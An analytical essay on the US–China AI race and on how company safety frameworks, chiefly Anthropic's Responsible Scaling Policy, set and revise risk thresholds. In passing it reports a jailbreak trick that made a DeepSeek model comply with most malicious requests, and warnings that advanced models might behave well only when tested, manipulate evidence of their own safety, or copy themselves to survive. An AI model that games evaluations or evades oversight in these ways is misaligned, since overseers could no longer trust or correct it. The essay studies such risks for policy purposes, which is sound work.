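The example assumes that China is certain to take the lead if the US slows down. Suppose instead that the chance is one in four, and that if the US slows down and stays ahead, the risk of an accident is 4%. The expected harm from slowing down is then 10 units (a quarter of 28 plus three quarters of 4), so the person who would have accepted a 28% risk should accept no more than 10%. The size of the American lead therefore matters a great deal, even to someone who is very afraid of China.

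### What leaders have said

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the performance of leading American models at a lower cost. Amodei responded that this made American limits on chip exports to China "even more existentially important". On 13 March OpenAI warned in its proposals for the White House's AI plan (Lehane, 2025) that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". According to MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025), OpenAI wanted the plan to ensure that "American-led AI prevails over CCP-led AI", referring to the Chinese Communist Party.

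Altman told a Senate committee on 8 May 2025 that the US was ahead of China by "not a huge amount of time" (Fox Business, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman*). He also stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025). A narrow lead over a dangerous rival could equally be a reason to seek an agreement with it. But the executives at the hearing asked for light regulation, which Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called a notable shift in position for some of them, including Altman.

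Anthropic has been the most specific. Its policy paper *2028* (May 2026) called the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI "among the greatest threats" to a good outcome, and said that tighter export controls might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A month later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

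His September essay on pacing kept the condition that American companies should not slow down alone while Chinese laboratories are free to advance, according to The Indian Express. He argued that widening the American lead over the next three to five years could give both sides more room to negotiate limits. He would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later add a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

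Alexandr Wang's emphasis has changed the most. In January 2025, as head of the data company Scale AI, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". In November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he published an essay warning that people could lose control of superintelligence. He wrote that researchers would have to leave the "default path", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

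None of these statements specifies how much accident risk a lead would justify. Anthropic has said how many months of lead it wants, but not how much danger it would accept to get it. Altman said in September 2026 that "no amount of American competitive pressure" should justify recklessness, which leaves open what Chinese competition might justify. A company that wanted a 12-month lead at any risk would have a capability target that moved whenever China advanced. A company that wanted the lead so that it had time to be careful might have a risk target, but it could make the same public statements.

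### The case for staying ahead

Dictators have always relied on people to watch, arrest and shoot others, and those people sometimes refuse. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove this dependence and allow repression on a far larger scale. If such a regime could never be overthrown, *D* might be a substantial fraction of *L*. Anthropic also points to Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners in April 2026 because the model could find and combine software weaknesses on its own. If a Chinese laboratory had built it first, the Chinese government would have been the first able to use it against American infrastructure.

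Some evidence also suggests that *q* is high. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures measure protection against misuse, though, so they are weaker evidence of whether a Chinese developer would lose control of its AI.

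The strongest part of the case is that a larger lead could also make American companies safer. Anthropic expects a neck-and-neck race to push companies in both countries into releasing models without prudent safety measures, and Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this expectation. Withholding chips slows China without making any American model more dangerous. Someone could therefore accept everything Amodei says about China and still want American companies to use the lead from export controls to take less accident risk.

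Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI is powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant, it is not obvious that the US would still control it.

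The comparison should also use a realistic outcome of an American lead. Amodei worries that it isn't safe to leave such powerful AI entirely to either governments or companies, and he wants new protections against its abuse inside the US. If an American lead could also end in tyranny, *D* is only the difference between the two outcomes, and the acceptable accident risk falls.

### How large the lead is

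In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. In December ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated the gap at six to seven months, and at 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories couldn't follow American ones closely. Chinese laboratories follow closely by training on the outputs of American models, adopting methods that others have already proved, and sometimes benefiting from leaks and smuggled chips.

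If so, slowing the leader also slows the follower. Suppose American companies held each new model back for another six months of testing. Chinese laboratories would have to wait about six months longer to learn from each one, so the gap might hardly change. The delay would not reduce the danger from models that American companies use internally, because the companies' research would continue at full speed.

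Limits on computing power would slow the research itself. ChinaTalk expects that the US would lose part of its lead under such limits but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If each step took ten times as much (an invented figure), a company that gave up half its computing power would lose only about a third of a step. China is also short of chips. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

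Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a related point about the safety laws American politicians were actually debating. Among other things, the main bills would have required the biggest companies to publish the rules their models follow. That requirement seems unlikely to use up a six-month lead.

It is difficult to test whether companies have slowed down as their lead over China grew. Altman gave no figure for the lead in 2025, and later estimates use different methods, so they don't show whether it has grown. The clearest possible example of a slowdown is Anthropic's six-week training delay. If every American company had delayed by the same amount and China had carried on unaffected, this would have used up about a fifth of a lead of six to seven months. But Anthropic attributed the delay to the need for better security and alignment, not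 to a comfortable lead over China.

Because Anthropic delayed alone, the national lead probably changed even less. The US is ahead of China as long as at least one American company is, so China gains almost nothing if Anthropic falls a few weeks behind OpenAI. Competition with China can justify keeping some American laboratory ahead, but not the race among American laboratories, which mostly sets their pace from month to month.

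Amodei's timetable has a similar problem. The agent swarms he warned of in September might be only six to 12 months away, but the larger lead that is supposed to make negotiation easier would take three to five years to build. Until then, his plan relies on democratic countries pacing themselves. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that he accepts that keeping their lead over China limits how far they can do this.

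### What the governments have answered

Trump rejected a slowdown within days of the essay, saying that the US was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times also condemned the proposal, as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto. This suspicion was understandable, since Amodei had called for tighter chip controls and a wider American lead along with restraint.

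At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and China agreed to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At a second summit, in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

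Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which ones are serious enough to pass on. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing it would help with safety but wouldn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

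Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI technology. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, though VOA notes that neither government put this in a written statement. At the regional summit there, Trump opposed global rules that might stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's call doesn't show that he would accept limits on China, because a country that is behind has good reason to welcome limits on the country ahead.

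Still, nobody has shown that Xi would refuse a pause. A post on the AI Impacts blog asks what prevents Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei from arranging one if they all want it, and whether the problem is that none of them can contact Xi. One answer is that they can't commit the American government either, and its president has said no. Amodei also considers a full global pause unlikely because compliance would be extremely hard to verify.

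### Selective use and a race of their own making

Companies tend to bring up China when it supports something they already want. In its March 2025 proposals, OpenAI also asked the government to protect its freedom to train models on copyrighted work, calling this "a matter of national security", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI comment to White House Office of Science & Technology Policy* (2025). A narrow lead may be a reason to relax copyright law, but a company that feared a Chinese lead as much as extinction would presumably also offer to share its best methods with American rivals, and none of the statements above includes such an offer.

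Anthropic's support for export controls is better evidence of sincerity, because the controls don't directly allow the company to take more risk, but they do hold back its foreign competitors. The American government is no more consistent, since it says it must win but has licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

Another objection is that the argument helps to create the race it describes. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Wang, the investor Marc Andreessen and others promoted the idea that America must beat China, and argues that this idea benefits them. Bauschard asks how China would react if the US obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China might negotiate, as Amodei hopes, or it might spend whatever it took to catch up. Anthropic itself calls the word "race" misleading, because there is no finish line after which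 one side has won for good. If so, there is also no point at which a company no longer has a reason to stay ahead and can safely slow down.

China would probably be competing whatever American executives said. Anthropic notes that Beijing began its main programmes to build a chip industry years before the US restricted exports. The executives' warnings seem more likely to have influenced Washington. Sixteen months after his Senate testimony, Altman agreed that American companies needed to slow down, and Trump refused because America had to stay ahead of China.

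## What company safety frameworks say about acceptable risk

A chief executive can say that competition doesn't justify recklessness without defining recklessness. Staff deciding whether a particular model is safe enough to release need a more definite standard, which a safety framework is supposed to provide.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now in its ninth version, 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI (2026) has separately published an account of how its practices fit Californian and European law, but it calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

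The table compares these with three frameworks from 2025: Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February) and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August). Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic issued four revisions between April and July 2026), so the 2025 wording may not be the latest.

| Framework | Words that set the standard | Probability of catastrophe | At the highest threshold |
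|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become "significantly more likely"; risks "justified by corresponding benefits" | None | Carries out planned work on security, monitoring and alignment; promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | None | Requires safeguards during development as well as before release |
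| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Risks reduced to "manageable levels" | None | Reviews a written safety case before release, and before large-scale internal use if the model could greatly speed up AI research |
| Meta, February 2025 | The model must not "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | None | Stops development |
| xAI, August 2025 | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | None, only a test score | Has no ladder of thresholds; may shut a system down in an emergency |

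xAI comes closest to a numerical limit, but a test score isn't a level of risk. If a model answers 4% of restricted questions and each attempt is independent, somebody who rephrases a question 20 times has a 56% chance of getting an answer. How dangerous that is depends on who is asking and what the answer lets them do.

Anthropic also uses numbers, but it describes the danger itself in words. A model reaches one of its thresholds if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also promises to show each unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees.

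One test in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is whether the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits" to the world, not just to the company. Applied as written, this test sets no fixed level of acceptable risk, because a more valuable system justifies more risk. A company that followed it would behave like the maximising developer in Trammell's model. The previous edition of the policy (2025) committed the company to keeping risks "below acceptable levels".

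Anthropic (2026) says the risk reports it now publishes every three to six months "quantify risk". But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its main claims about misaligned models in words, not numbers. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe hidden misalignment affecting all its behaviour, and "somewhat likely" that the company would prevent catastrophic harm from such a model. Readers could reasonably take these phrases to mean 1% and 70%, in which case the chance that a model is misaligned in this way and causes catastrophic harm is at most 0.3%. They could also reasonably take them to mean 5% and 55%, in which case it is at most 2.25%, more than seven times as high.

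### The same capability at different levels of risk

Suppose a model gives people real help with making a dangerous virus, and one in 1,000 of them carries out an attack. The model has crossed the same capability threshold in each row below, and all the figures are invented.

| Who can use the model | Would-be attackers a year | Share that safeguards stop | Expected attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
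| Anyone, with no filter | 1,000 | 0% | 1 |
| Anyone, with a filter | 1,000 | 99% | 0.01 |
| Vetted laboratories, with no filter | 1 | 0% | 0.001 |

The risk differs by a factor of 1,000 between the first row and the last. It can also change while the model stays the same. If somebody steals the model from a vetted laboratory and posts it online, the risk goes from the level in the last row to the level in the first.

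OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes reviewing a model before employees use it, and again before outsiders do, to decide whether the protections are sufficient for its "capabilities and access". During training, when OpenAI is less sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on isolating and monitoring the model. These reviews come closer to judging risk than a capability threshold alone, but OpenAI still has to decide what counts as sufficient.

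A recent disagreement over Anthropic's models shows that crossing a threshold need not mean that catastrophic risk is high. Anthropic's highest threshold, for AI that automates research, is met if a model could replace the company's researchers, or if AI capabilities are improving at double the usual rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

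*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used figures in Anthropic's private version of the report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of the required doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. But the danger does not jump between 1.97 and 2, so whether the threshold has been crossed matters mainly because of what Anthropic has promised to do once it is.

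On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the safety documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's definition lets it act on a doubling it only expects. This makes sense for an early warning, since the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time that progress shows up in test results. The definition also means that crossing the threshold doesn't imply that any existing model has become more dangerous.

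### Anthropic's plans and its advice to the industry

For each of four thresholds, Anthropic lists its own plans and its recommendations for all frontier developers. It says it will carry out its plans whatever other companies do, but that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally.

The gap between what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends grows with the danger. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard continuously, but doesn't guarantee this. For models that could help a well-funded team design new weapons, it recommends protection that even such a team would be unlikely to defeat. This would probably mean security at about the fourth of the five levels that the research organisation RAND has defined for guarding AI models against theft.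 Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the threat. For automated research, it says it can't make guarantees alone "about the safety level of AI this advanced".

Anthropic justifies the split with the familiar argument that a company which pauses alone leaves the least careful developers in the lead. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

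At the automated research threshold, Anthropic plans to try unconventional ways to protect its models from the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It will test its models' alignment systematically and try to outperform the outsiders it pays to find ways round its safeguards. At least one outside reviewer must examine its reports on all this, but none of these plans requires Anthropic to stop if the results are bad.

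### When rivals' risk counts

The framework also covers cases where Anthropic decides that the absolute risk from AI across the industry is high but wants to go ahead partly because its own contribution, the marginal risk, is small. Anthropic must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much that comparison affected the decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying the framework, normally approve risk reports. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose the board, must also approve the report.

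This is a written relative risk rule with conditions. The conditions have some value, because a company that must publicly admit that the total danger is high will find it harder to treat its own small share as reassuring. But the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls about the framework, presumably including whether marginal risk played a major role. Anthropic also defines marginal risk by reference to the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems. Some of those risks may be avoidable if Anthropic's own choices affect how fast its rivals move.

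An appendix sets out when Anthropic must delay, depending on what its competitors do. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the automated research threshold. The first three rows summarise the appendix, and the last row gives the main case the appendix doesn't cover.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
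| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close, and at least one may be careless | None |

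The last row closely resembles the present, since the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. The burden of proof also makes delay less likely, because Anthropic needs clear evidence that it leads, or strong evidence that all the relevant competitors are careful. It admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell, so one secretive rival is enough to release it from the second promise. In Polborn's model, too, the least careful player sets the level of caution for everyone.

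These are minimum promises. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, and its six-week training delay shows it is willing to wait while rivals release models. But Anthropic chose to delay, and an outsider couldn't have predicted that from the appendix.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment of the February 2026 rewrite that introduced this structure, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the change to excuse weakening their own promises. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic has abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop by itself if it can't show that the risk is under control. Both descriptions of the rewrite are fair. The earlier promise was stronger as written,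 but nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept it while a careless rival was overtaking it.

### OpenAI's and Meta's comparisons

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger has actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

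This last condition would prevent a downward spiral in standards if every company followed it, because none could be the first to undercut the others. But a single company without such a rule could repeatedly lower its safeguards, and OpenAI would be allowed to follow part of the way each time. The check on overall risk wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since relaxing a safeguard adds little danger when an attacker can already use the rival's model.

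Meta's threshold itself depends on what other companies have released. Under its 2025 framework, Meta stops development if a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to catastrophe and it can't reduce that risk. Suppose another company releases an equally dangerous model a month before Meta finishes its own. Meta's model would no longer uniquely enable an attack, because an attacker could use the earlier one, so the strictest rule in the table might not apply to Meta at all. Google DeepMind's framework is conditional in a more general way, since the company warned in 2025 that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

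Ziosi and colleagues found that AI companies measure marginal risk against different baselines, which can change whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's lower threshold for biological weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. A model that offers no more help than its competitors could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's.

Anthropic's framework uses several baselines. For new biological weapons, the baseline is what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. For automated research, it is the pace of progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. For marginal risk, it is the systems its rivals have now. An advantage of a fixed date is that any danger added since then still counts, however many companies added it. If the baseline is rivals' current systems, each release can raise it, which makes the next release look safer.

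### An outside assessment

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares the published policies of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For the paper, researchers at SaferAI scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks and decides who is responsible.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a great deal by copying others. For analysing and evaluating risk, the best existing practices combined would score only 39%.

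The researchers want companies to set safeguards in three steps. A company first states its risk tolerance, for example less than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that its model contributes to an attack killing 1,000 people. It then chooses a measurable indicator of the danger, such as the share of novices who can complete a laboratory task with the model's help. Finally, it decides how strong its safeguards must be given that result, perhaps measured by the number of hours expert testers need to get past the filter. (These examples are invented.) A risk model has to show why, say, 100 hours is enough to keep the danger within the tolerance. AI companies have versions of the last two steps but not the first, so outsiders can't check why they chose a particular level of protection.

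The study also found that companies leave themselves a lot of discretion. Most use phrases such as "may consider" about important actions like pausing development, and several measure risk relative to competitors. Anthropic did much better than the others at giving an executive responsibility for risk, scoring 75% when the median was zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

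The study measures whether a policy contains a commitment, not whether the company acts safely, so a low score doesn't prove that a company is reckless. The company could have a strict limit that it keeps private. The study first appeared in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so Anthropic's score presumably reflects an older version.

Companies also have a legal reason to be vague. A California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. It is much easier to show that a company has exceeded a numerical limit than that its argument wasn't "strong".

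### Whether such uncertain probabilities can be limits

The developers' case against numerical limits is partly practical. Anthropic says AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be necessary. An estimate of catastrophic risk could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000, the same model might therefore pass or fail depending on who did the calculation, and that would usually be someone at the company that wants to release it. NASA managers' reassuring risk estimate for the space shuttle did more harm than good. A written argument at least lets a reviewer see which step is weak.

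Thresholds can also be useful without measuring risk. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with METR in 2023 to develop this kind of policy, says one of the original aims was to create "forcing functions". If a company has said it can't safely train a particular model without certain safeguards, its staff have a reason to build them in time. This works even if nobody can say whether the safeguards reduce the risk to 1% or 0.01%.

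SaferAI's researchers answer that a company without an explicit risk tolerance still has an implicit one, set by the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders can't easily examine this implicit tolerance. Outsiders can also easily see when a company weakens a published numerical limit. A change from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 visibly allows ten times as much risk, whereas a company can loosen what it means by "sufficiently minimize" without changing the words.

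Safety engineers don't rely on the number alone either, since the FAA and ONR both combine their limits with other requirements. Engineers can also allow for uncertainty by requiring the pessimistic end of an estimate to meet the limit. If a developer's limit were 1 in 10,000 and it thought the risk lay between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000, it would have to add safeguards or learn more until the upper figure fell below the limit. Uncertainty would then delay a release, giving the company a strong incentive to reduce the uncertainty. A "strong argument" standard could have the same effect, but Anthropic acknowledges that one party's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

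The engineers' reply seems persuasive for misuse. A company can measure how often testers get past its filters and how many accounts ask about pathogens, even if the final estimate is rough. The reply is less persuasive for misaligned models, which may behave well only because they recognise a test. Anthropic warns that advanced systems might have manipulated much of the evidence about their own safety. The pessimistic estimate of risk could then be so high that any strict limit would amount to a ban. None of these companies has adopted such a policy, though some people would consider it right.

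OpenAI's latest proposal also relies on capability thresholds. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. To judge how close a model is to a threshold, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it considers the closest thing to an IQ score for AI. The first safeguard developers would have to demonstrate is adequate human monitoring of the system. OpenAI accepts that an intelligence score doesn't show whether anyone can control the model.

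## How the frameworks changed as models advanced

A threshold restrains a company only if the company keeps it in place as its models approach it. A developer with a risk target may still have good reason to revise its framework, because it may learn that a danger is larger or smaller than it thought. In that case, some revisions should require more protection, and the launch date of the next model shouldn't affect them. If commercial pressure drives the revisions, the company will tend to loosen rules shortly before they would cause a delay. If the company is moving to a relative risk rule, it will start to make its commitments depend on what its rivals do.

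Anthropic's record is the easiest to check because the company publishes reasons for its revisions. The table sorts the main changes listed in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and in its online log. Raising a threshold counts as loosening because a more capable model can then go without the extra measures.

| Version | Models at the time | Stricter | Looser | Mainly clearer |
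|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Allows six months between full rounds of testing, not three; drops a fixed safety margin | Redefines safety levels as sets of safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two months before Claude Opus 4 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No longer promises to define the next level's tests in advance | Splits the AI research threshold in two |
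| 2.2, May 2025 | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 | None | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the security standard | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic has its first Mythos-class models | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Drops the commitment to pause alone | None |
| 3.1, early April 2026 | The month Mythos Preview went to selected partners | None | None | Redefines the automated research threshold; says Anthropic may still choose to pause |
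| 3.2, late April 2026 | Same month | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review and approve the reviewers | None | None |
| 3.3, May 2026 | The month before Mythos-class models became generally available | Counts new weapons as harmful as COVID-19, not only far worse ones | Counts only models that can replace a scarce weapons expert | Minor changes of terms |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A week before the date of the models METR reviewed | Must disclose that it has redacted a report | Makes the automated research threshold harder to meet; guarantees full reports to 200 employees, not all regular-clearance staff | Lets several reviewers divide up a report |

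In 2026 Anthropic mostly tightened its rules on reporting and review. Most of the rules it loosened could have required it to stop or to add protection.

### The first four versions

When Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, its best public model was Claude 2. According to GovAI, the company promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This promise stayed in the policy through version 2.2. Anthropic never specified an acceptable level of risk, but the promise worked like a risk target, because falling behind on safety would slow the company down.

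The promise had an exception. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, because it would then add little to the danger itself. The policy therefore already allowed Anthropic, in an emergency, to judge its own risk relative to the risk others had created.

That version also followed a review of the policy's first year, which found that Anthropic had fallen short in four places. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, reasoning that rushing made the tests worse. In one area it hadn't designed its tests to establish the required safety margin, a sixfold scale-up of the model. Anthropic replaced that margin with informal estimates because nobody could yet measure it with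 confidence.

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, which is surely true of the three-day delay. Its reasons for the changes are also plausible. But a company that relaxes a requirement after missing it will always appear to comply with its policy.

The same version removed an early rule that a model able to copy itself and survive without human help would automatically trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first described, didn't justify those safeguards, and made it a reason for further testing instead. If that was right, the old rule would have slowed the company down for little benefit, and a developer with a risk target would have changed it too.

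The change in May 2025 is harder to judge. Just before applying its higher security standard for the first time, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves the standard had to stop. It extended the standard's exclusion from highly sophisticated insiders working for a state to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and that these people were more likely to trick the safeguards than to steal a model. It added that few employees could steal one.

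On that reasoning, the change hardly affected the risk. But Anthropic relaxed the standard eight days before it had to meet it, and outsiders don't know whether the company would have met the old one.

### Dropping the pause commitment

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the dangers of a misaligned model. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

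Two weeks later, Anthropic released its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which has no threshold for entry-level research. Its threshold for automated research is far higher and requires the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Amodei has said that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models that month, so it was about to face harder decisions.

Anthropic attributed the rewrite to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be safer if all developers held back, but a developer that holds back alone achieves little. Its earlier policy had committed it to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels "without regard to" what others did. Anthropic now argued that total risk is what matters to society, and that a company pausing alone might increase it. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen and that it was changing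 the rule in anticipation.

Suppose Anthropic's acceptable level had been a 1% risk of catastrophe, its next model carried a 3% risk, and a rival's model carried 5% (invented figures). Under the old promise, Anthropic would have had to wait for better safeguards. Now it could go ahead if it published the comparison with its rival's model and got approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

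There is a good case for changing such a rule early. A company that expects to break a promise misleads people by leaving it in place, and the public can examine a new rule more calmly before a crisis than during one. Defenders of the rewrite also say that a company which stopped work over today's models might seem to be raising a false alarm, and so lose influence it would need later.

But the argument supports a smaller change than the one Anthropic made. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and strengthened the exception for when a careless rival is about to overtake it. Instead it reversed the default, so that it must delay only when it has good evidence about its competitors. It also withdrew the pause commitment before keeping it required a large sacrifice, which is when such a commitment is most valuable.

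Some people who want AI development to stop didn't want Anthropic's old policy to be the reason. One of them, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic should stop scaling up its models and campaign for a pause. But this person thinks stopping because of the policy would have looked as if the company had made foolish promises, taken itself out of the race and then tried to hold everybody else back. They think Anthropic was right to abandon the policy but should be held accountable for breaking its word.

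Nathan Calvin, who criticised Anthropic for giving up its commitment to stop unilaterally, also complained that it had written a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" that contains no binding commitments on how it uses models internally. If regulators enforce only that document, Anthropic could loosen its main policy without legal consequences.

Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi. He also listed safety measures from the past year that had cost the company money, including keeping Mythos-class models from general release until June. He thought the delay had probably used up a significant part of the company's several-month lead. This is evidence that Anthropic will still make sacrifices for safety after dropping the promise, although nothing obliges it to do so again.

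Defenders can also point to Anthropic's replacement for the promise, which includes public safety goals with deadlines. One goal was to build a system that finds ways past Anthropic's biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic assesses its own progress, and it can still release models if it misses a goal.

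### Moving thresholds

Anthropic has defined its threshold for automated research in three ways since February 2026. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) that it meant doubling the rate of AI progress.

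The second is harder, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computers. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Version 3.1, in April, compared the actual rate of progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. In July Anthropic added a second comparison, with the fastest sustained progress it had seen before AI contributed significantly. For example, if the fastest earlier rate was 10 points a year, and the current rate is 12 but would be 6 without AI's help (invented figures again), progress has doubled under the April definition. Under the July definition, it would have to reach 20 points a year to count as doubled.

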